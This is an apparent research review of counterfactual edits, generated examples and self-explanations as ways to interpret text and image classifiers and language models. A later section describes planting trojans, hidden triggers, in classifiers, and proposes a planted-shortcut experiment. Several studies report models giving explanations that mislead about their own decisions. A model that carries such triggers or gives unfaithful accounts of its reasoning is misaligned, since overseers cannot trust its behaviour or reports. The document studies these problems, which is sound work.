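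In one of the paper's examples, a reading comprehension model had to say how Ann would travel to Linda's home, and it answered "by train". To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE replaced "the train station" in Linda's letter with "your home on foot", which obviously matters. It also changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small". The second edit may have helped to change the answer, or the editor may have produced "house" simply because it fits better after "home".

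Restoring "town" and running the model again would show whether the new label depends on that change. The same test works for any edit if one undoes the changes one at a time, leaving each undone if the new label survives, until no remaining change can be undone without losing the label. The process has to be cumulative because, if either of two changes is enough on its own, undoing each one separately leaves the new label in place both times, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

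The labels used to train the editor may also affect its edits. Ross and colleagues trained one version on human labels and another on the classifier's own predictions, which may differ from the human labels where the classifier makes mistakes. For film reviews, the average edit size was similar, at 18.5% with human labels and 17.3% with the classifier's predictions.

### GYC, CLOSS, CREST and iFlip

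GYC, the method in *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021), has no separately trained editor. It adjusts the internal states of the language model GPT-2 until the model reproduces the input, then adjusts them further to raise a classifier's score for the target label. A third term in the objective rewards variety, partly to keep the output from collapsing back into near-copies of the input, which reveal nothing about the classifier.

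Some of the examples in the GYC paper also show why each edit needs checking. When the aim was to change the location in "My friend lives in beautiful London", one of the three outputs only changed "beautiful" to "gorgeous". When the aim was to move a news sentence from "world" to a science topic, in one output the country was at war with "piracy at international waters". If the classifier labels that as science, the edit is valid and has exposed a mistake, but it isn't an example of science news.

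CLOSS (Fern and Pope, 2021) replaces individual words. It uses the classifier's gradients and a language model to propose substitutes, then estimates how much each substitution contributes to changing the label, averaged over different combinations with the others. This averaging accounts for substitutions that change the label only when made together. CREST (Treviso and colleagues, 2023) resembles MiCE, but it uses a trained component called a rationaliser, instead of raw gradients, to choose which words to blank out.

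*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, the most recent of these methods. A large language model edits the text, and the classifier labels the result. If the label isn't the target, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, a critique written by the language model, or a combination of these. The loop stops at the first success because further revisions sometimes undid it.

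The table compares iFlip with FIZLE, a method that simply asks for an edit once. Both use Llama 3.3 70B to edit inputs for a BERT classifier. Similarity is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and the edit, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction:

| Data | FIZLE: flip rate, similarity | iFlip with written critique | iFlip with combined feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
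| IMDb | 92.4%, 0.87 | 99.6%, 0.90 | 100%, 0.90 |
| AG News | 41.6%, 0.71 | 90.0%, 0.53 | 97.5%, 0.46 |
| SNLI, editing the premise | 40.2%, 0.90 | 56.6%, 0.82 | 59.2%, 0.86 |
| SNLI, editing the hypothesis | 53.4%, 0.93 | 68.0%, 0.86 | 60.2%, 0.93 |

On film reviews, iFlip improves both measures. On AG News, it more than doubles the flip rate, but its edits are much further from the original. Some of that distance is unavoidable, since a business item has to change meaning to become a sports item. Similarity therefore can't be used to judge whether an edit is larger than necessary without knowing how far the nearest valid edit is from the original.

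These results aren't directly comparable with MiCE's, because the classifiers and distance measures differ. But both methods can change nearly every label on IMDb, and natural language inference is harder for iFlip. Even with repeated attempts and these two kinds of feedback, Llama failed to change 32% to 43% of the SNLI labels.

### Asking a language model to edit its own input

A large language model can act as both classifier and editor. It labels an input, and a user then asks it how to change the input to get the other label. This removes the need for a separate editor, but the model has to predict its own behaviour.

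Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured minimality exactly by building three small datasets that contain every possible combination of a few features. In the first, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education. In the second, it predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. In the third, it predicts whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each dataset has between 1,600 and 1,936 inputs, so the researchers could ask a model about all of them and look up the nearest input with the other label.

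They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging over the features. The result runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite extremes. For valid edits, they then calculated the excess distance:

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest valid edit

Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and a model classifies it as below $1.5 million. The nearest house the model classifies as above that price is identical except that it has 4,000 square feet. Areas in the dataset span 9,500 square feet and there are four features, so the distance between the two houses is 1,000/9,500 divided by four, or 0.026. If the model gives the largest house in the dataset as its edit, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.643, which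 exceeds the minimum by about 0.62. If it gives a house with 3,500 square feet instead, the distance is only 0.013, but the edit is invalid because the label doesn't change.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They first asked for any edit that would change the answer, and separately for the smallest one, with an explanation of how they measured distance. These are the averages over the seven models:

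| Dataset | Any edit: validity | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: validity | Smallest edit: excess distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

When the models weren't asked for a small edit, their edits nearly always changed their own answer but were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to raise its prediction above $1.5 million, it returned the largest possible house in 46% of cases. On the heart disease data, 34% of its edits were at one extreme or the other. These edits are trivially valid and don't help to locate the boundary, since they would look much the same for any model that predicts higher prices for bigger houses. A patient with a blood pressure of 135 might learn that 110 would have changed the prediction, when 130 would have been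 enough.

When the models had to make the smallest edit, most edits stopped short of the boundary. This failure is more misleading because the explanation makes a false prediction about the model. The excess distances in the last column cover only the valid edits, so their low values don't show that the models located the boundary accurately. A tiny edit succeeds when the original input is already next to the boundary, and it can't overshoot by much. A model that always moved one feature by one step in the right direction would produce the same pattern, even if it had no information about where its boundary was.

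The share of edits that exactly matched a nearest valid input rose from 2.89% to 14.9%, averaged over all models and datasets. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had no clear advantage.

Both failures are easy to detect by running the model again. If an edit goes too far, a program can move it back towards the original until the label changes back. This finds the boundary by testing the model and relies little on the model's own explanation.

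### Why the edits miss

Mayne and colleagues first checked whether their set-up had caused the trade-off. With Llama 3.3 70B, it persisted under three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each request. (The paper describes the distance test as using house prices, but the figures for the original measure match its income results.) The trade-off also persisted across the models at temperature 1.

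They then looked at three possible causes. One was that a model's answers might be too unstable to have a clear boundary. To test this, they had o3 reword the income question 50 times and gave every version to Llama at temperature 1. Llama's answers varied only within a narrow range, and 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 wordings. Instability therefore probably doesn't explain Llama's invalid edits on the income data, but they didn't repeat the test for the other models.

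The models might also have failed because they couldn't work with the distance measure. To test this, the models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models without extended reasoning scored 58% to 72%, while the two DeepSeek-R1 models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%. Poor arithmetic may therefore contribute to some models' failures, but it can't explain o3's.

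The remaining question was whether the model predicted its own answers. None of the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B reasoning traces examined contained an explicit attempt to predict how the model would answer the revised question. The traces relied on general ideas about the housing market and often referred to some other model's boundary. The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan with instructions to propose at least five edits and predict its own answer to each. Many of the predictions were wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

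One suggested explanation for poor self-prediction is that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. The experiment supports poor self-prediction as the cause, but most of the evidence comes from one model on one dataset. Reasoning traces may also leave out some of what determines the answer.

### Replies and later tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of whether explanations are faithful don't suit language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. A single run is therefore weak evidence. This is a reasonable objection to tests of this kind in general, but it carries less weight here because Llama's invalid edits mostly stayed invalid across 50 rewordings.

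A more favourable result comes from some of the same researchers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions and explain their answers in ordinary prose. Another model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The questions came from existing datasets and differed in at most two features. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

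gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.06 of a possible 0.30, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

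This is consistent with the earlier study. An explanation can help by showing which features matter and in which direction, even if it doesn't show how far they would have to change to change the label. Someone who reads that a large area raised a house's predicted price can guess the answer for a much larger house, but still doesn't know whether the boundary is at 4,000 or 6,000 square feet.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that language models often struggle even to name the feature that matters most in their decisions. The models chose between two options described by four attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of a drug. A simple statistical model fitted to each language model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones. The attribute a language model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time.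 The inferred attribute is an estimate, so some mismatches may be due to errors in the statistical model.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that finds odd behaviour in a language model and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became substantially better at this, including on types of prompt they hadn't seen in training.

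The models didn't seem to improve because of special access to their own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own written explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. Both results could be right, because a model's explanation might contain information about the model that it doesn't use when it learns to predict the effects of edits.

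*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that such training changes the model, so a prompt edit recorded as changing the answer at the start may no longer do so later. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model's explanations follow its new behaviour rather than its original behaviour, even though the training labels stay fixed.

Two studies from September 2026 tested self-generated edits again, on longer and more natural texts. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and sentence pairs. Larger models' edits changed their own answers far more often. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across all settings,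 the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The edits generally stayed close to the originals, but Kalyvas and colleagues didn't measure how close they could have been. In the example from their prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit changes the label, but it reverses every criticism, so it can't show whether reversing just one would have been enough.

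Their study also shows that more convincing edits can change the label less often. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. These edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important. But for the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%.

In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make a small, plausible change to a medical exam question that would make a specified different answer correct. Of 900 attempts, 228 succeeded. Among the failures, 57% left the model's answer unchanged and 26% altered too much of the case. These roughly match the two kinds of failure in the 2025 study. Most of the rest restated the target answer without changing any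 clinical facts.

Success rates varied widely and didn't follow from medical knowledge. MedGemma 27B, a model specialised for medicine, succeeded in 63% of its edits. A DeepSeek-R1 model answered 82% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 10% of its edits. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier validity figures, because automated judges also had to find each edit plausible and limited. No clinician checked the judges' verdicts.

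In one successful edit, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 units to the target answer of 3,000. This is the right change for the medical question, but it doesn't show whether the model itself would still have answered 1,500 units for a 90 kg patient, because no one tested that weight.

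## Whether generating examples counts as interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Ding and colleagues generated GenNLI's hypotheses for this purpose, and the reasoning behind such a use goes roughly like this:

1. The examples come from the same parameters that classify.
2. What differs between labels in the examples is what moves the classifier's decisions.
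3. A reader can see those differences.
4. So the reader learns how the classifier decides.

Each premise is true of only some classifiers. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "how the classifier decides" could mean anything from the words it links to a label to the computation inside the network.

### Do the examples come from the classifier?

GenNLI writes hypotheses with the same network that scores them, so the premise about parameters is true as long as the samples come from the finished model. But shared parameters don't guarantee similar behaviour, as the mixture of film reviews and recipes showed.

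GenNLI generates and classifies with the same parameters, so its examples necessarily reflect some of the probabilities it uses to classify. If it often generates "sleeping" under the label "contradiction", it gives that word a high probability there. The same probability enters the score when it classifies a hypothesis with the word in the same position.

The premise is weaker for images made by searching for inputs to a discriminative classifier, where a trained generator can supply part of the image. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses no generator. It collects real photographs with the chosen label and adjusts a new image until the classifier's activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those for the photographs.

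This replaces the generator's influence with the influence of the photographs. If many llama photographs contain fences, the fences affect the activations that the new image has to match, even if the llama score doesn't depend on fences. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for units inside the network by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which can keep background grass out of the image generated for a bird's beak.

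They also ran the classifier on the finished pictures, a sensible check for any method. A ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, but to only 21% of those from a standard search and 29% of those from MACO, a newer method, although both try to maximise the label's score.

### Do the visible differences move decisions?

They do in the toy reviews, because the words are independent once the label is fixed. This no longer holds when features are correlated, as in the example of the cheap blood-pressure cuff.

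One reply is that the samples at least narrow the search. A feature that differs sharply between labels is a reasonable suspect, and someone can then change that feature in real inputs to see whether the classifier responds. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show how to do this for text classifiers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
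2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second round on held-out data confirms them.
3. A screening step looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict the associated label unusually often here.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the label still fits.
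5. The classifier runs on both versions. The pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

On MultiNLI, the procedure reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis had the largest effects, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. RoBERTa barely responded to three contradiction patterns that BERT used. No description of the training data could have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

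The pattern with the strongest association failed the test on both models. It combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis, and its odds ratio for contradiction is 10. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this is a doubtful example because removing the pattern still lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few edits to reach significance.

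They also tested 13 patterns made of sentiment words in film reviews, and BERT used none of them by this standard. The edited reviews had to stay positive or negative, so other words presumably still expressed the sentiment. This suggests that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, though it could still depend on sentiment words in general.

In an audit of 100 edits, 6 did not keep the correct label. The editor also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound on the effect of each one. And the procedure can only find patterns that someone can write as a program, which excludes most differences in topic or style.

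Generated examples could replace the language model in step 1. For instance, the generated contradictions about sleeping, which fit many premises, suggest a pattern to test. For the premise about a person throwing a ball, an editor could replace "A person is sleeping in a chair" with "A person is standing with their arms folded". If the probability of contradiction drops sharply over many such edits, the classifier relies on the word "sleeping".

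### Can readers see the differences?

GenNLI's near-copies make this hard, as the missing "no" in the water-gun example showed, and greedy decoding can hide the label's effect altogether.

The best evidence on what people learn from generated examples comes from images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked ten people to predict the responses of units inside the image classifier Inception-V1. For each unit, participants saw synthetic images from an optimisation search that activated it either strongly or weakly, then guessed which of two new photographs would activate it more. In another condition, they saw real photographs that activated the unit strongly or weakly instead of the synthetic images.

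Zimmermann and colleagues then gave 323 crowd workers a harder test. Someone who understands what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how changing an image affects the response. Participants therefore saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
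| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Synthetic images helped in both studies, but never more than natural photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues repeated their experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and nearly four seconds faster on the trials they got right.

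In the covering task, two simple rules that use no information about the unit did almost as well as people who were shown synthetic images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible scored 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch.

Natural images may have lost their advantage in the covering task because resemblance no longer helped. A reference photograph of a dog's face shares fur, grass and a garden with other dog photographs, so a viewer can use it to pick the right photograph without knowing which of these features matters. In the covering task, the viewer chooses between two copies of the same photograph, which share all of these features. Borowski and colleagues considered whether natural references had an unfair advantage in their task, and replied that such explanations are mainly meant to predict responses to natural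 inputs.

Both studies concern units inside a network and one search method. The researchers chose images with extreme activations to give participants the best chance, so the scores are probably close to an upper limit.

Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL, a 2025 successor, differently, by asking 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a label or a set of reference images, and to describe other pictures in their own words. VITAL's pictures got higher ratings than those of competing methods, and the descriptions were closer to the correct label. But people could give a picture a high score without learning anything about the classifier. If a classifier recognises llamas partly by fences, a faithful picture should contain fences. Those fences might make people less likely to call it a llama, so a method could score higher by leaving them out and hiding the classifier's flaw.

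### Tests with text

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to related questions, with or without its written explanations. With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

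Language models used as judges gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so experiments with language model judges are a poor guide to what people learn.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found another problem with using language models as readers. They gave the models an explanation of a text classifier and had them predict its labels for new texts. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the task and the names of the labels scored above 70%. These models must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier,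 probably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations usually raised the scores slightly and changed few predictions.

Hiding the label names created a different loophole. When the labels became "Class_0" and "Class_1", a dummy explanation scored best, ahead of every real concept-based method in the comparison. It only revealed the original names, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon", and contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

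Label-conditioned examples would have the same problem. A reader who saw a generated item about the Dallas Cowboys would know at once that Class_1 means sports, and could then label most new items correctly. A fair test would have to compare generated examples with such a dummy and focus on texts that the classifier gets wrong. Poché and colleagues recommend both precautions. They also found that explanations helped most clearly when labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

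### Four meanings of "how the classifier decides"

Suppose a sentence-pair classifier often writes about sleeping when it has to produce a contradiction. A reader could draw four kinds of conclusion:

| Kind of claim | Example | What generated examples contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the learned distribution | 12% of the contradictions it generates mention sleep | Direct evidence, given enough samples at temperature 1 |
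| Hypothesis about a decision rule | It treats "sleeping" as evidence for contradiction whatever the premise is | A reason to suspect the rule |
| Prediction about new inputs | It will answer "contradiction" even if the man in the premise is asleep | A prediction to test |
| Account of internal mechanism | Part of the network responds to "sleeping" and overrides the premise | Almost nothing without measurements inside the network |

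Generating examples counts as interpretability if describing the learned distribution is enough. Such a description is useful by itself, for instance to someone who wants to know which stereotypes a model has absorbed. A claim about the learned distribution is also the only one of the four that sampling can establish without a further experiment.

Generated examples are a source of ideas about a classifier's decision rule, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures in the same way. A prediction can get the direction of an effect right and still miss the point at which the label changes, as happened when Mayne and colleagues asked language models for minimal edits.

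Claims about a classifier's mechanism need a different tool, such as relevance scores. Görgün and colleagues used these scores to find the three channels in a late layer that contributed most to a label, then made a picture for each. For "zebra", the pictures showed stripes and fur texture, but they only suggested what the channels respond to.

### Planting a shortcut

A direct way to test whether examples reveal a decision rule is to build a classifier whose rule is known. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) does this for image classifiers. The researchers planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer, and judged seven methods of generating images by whether they helped people discover the triggers. They also tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an existing image, which often failed even when given images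 containing the trigger.

For a classifier like GenNLI, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Add "today" to 90% of the contradictions in the training data and to 10% of the other hypotheses.
2. Add a decoy by ending 80% of the hypotheses that contain "today" with an exclamation mark, whatever their label.
3. Train one classifier on this data and another on data where both additions are equally common under every label.
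4. Add and remove "today" and the exclamation mark in test pairs, to confirm which of them each classifier uses.
5. Generate hypotheses from both classifiers, using the same premises under every label.
6. Ask readers who don't know about the additions to name any shortcut they suspect, and to predict the labels of new pairs.

The exclamation mark is a decoy that tests whether readers can tell a visible difference between labels from one that affects the classifier's decision. It would appear in 72% of contradictions and 8% of the other hypotheses, so it would be nine times as common in contradictions, as would "today". But once a hypothesis contains "today", the exclamation mark is equally likely under every label and adds nothing to the log-likelihood ratio. A classifier that fits the data well would therefore generate many exclamation marks but give them no weight. Readers who report both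 features have noticed how the labels' examples differ, but haven't learned which difference the classifier uses.

Step 4 is necessary because training on a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. Repeating the experiment with weaker shortcuts would also be worthwhile. Anyone would notice a word that appears in 90% of one label's examples, but few people will read the hundreds of samples needed to detect a ten-point difference. Another group of readers should get ordinary training examples instead of generated ones, since natural images did at least as well as synthetic ones in the studies with people.

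### What the source text and label already reveal

The argument for generated examples also relies on the unstated assumption that the reader couldn't have worked out the same thing without them. This is doubtful when GenNLI copies from the premise. Given the premise "A man is playing a flute" and the label "entailment", anyone could have written "A flute is being played by a man". The example shows that GenNLI can produce a correct entailment, but it gives little idea of how it would label a difficult pair.

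Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a classifier understands negation (U) or merely follows word overlap, with an exception for a dropped "no" (O). After seeing an example, the reader's odds become

new odds of U over O = old odds × P(example | U) / P(example | O)

If both kinds of classifier would write "A child is holding a water gun" with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is one and the example doesn't change the odds, even if it is fluent, correct and typical of the classifier. An odd phrase such as GenNLI's man "sitting in a bike" is more informative, because a competent writer would rarely produce it. But it is evidence about how well GenNLI writes, and has no clear connection to how GenNLI chooses a label.

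An input-only baseline measures how much a reader could have guessed from the input alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this for written explanations by having a predictor guess the model's answer to a changed input before and after seeing the explanation. The improvement is the explanation's contribution. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models' explanations of their own odd behaviour. Before special training, the explanations gave five predicting models no improvement over the transcript alone. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones.

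The same baseline has exposed a problem with methods that describe a model's activations in words. These methods feed activations from a target model into a second language model, the verbaliser, which answers questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of them, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. For the baseline, they gave the language model the original text and the question, with no activations:

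| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the input text alone on average, so good scores on these questions don't show that a verbaliser has revealed anything about the target model. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the input text from the activations and answer many of the questions from the reconstruction. So a verbaliser might succeed by recovering the input and then using its own knowledge.

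To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target model on facts about invented people. LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. They then reversed the set-up so that the verbaliser knew the facts and the target model didn't. The verbaliser still gave the "right" answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the target model can't have supplied the facts.

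Other researchers have designed tests that can't be solved from the input text alone. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluates its verbalisers on questions whose answers are absent from the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses models that each have a secret word and forces them all to give the same neutral reply, so any information about the word has to come from the model's internal state.

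For GenNLI, one group of readers would see premises and labels, and another would also see the generated hypotheses. Both groups would predict how the classifier labels new pairs, including many that it gets wrong. A third group should see human-written hypotheses for the same premises and labels, because any well-chosen example might help a reader understand the task.

A stricter version would use two classifiers that often disagree. Each would generate hypotheses from the same premises and labels. Readers would see both sets of hypotheses, along with a few of each classifier's decisions, and try to match each set to its classifier. The premises and labels would not help, because they are the same for both. If both sets were near-copies of their premises, readers would probably do no better than chance.
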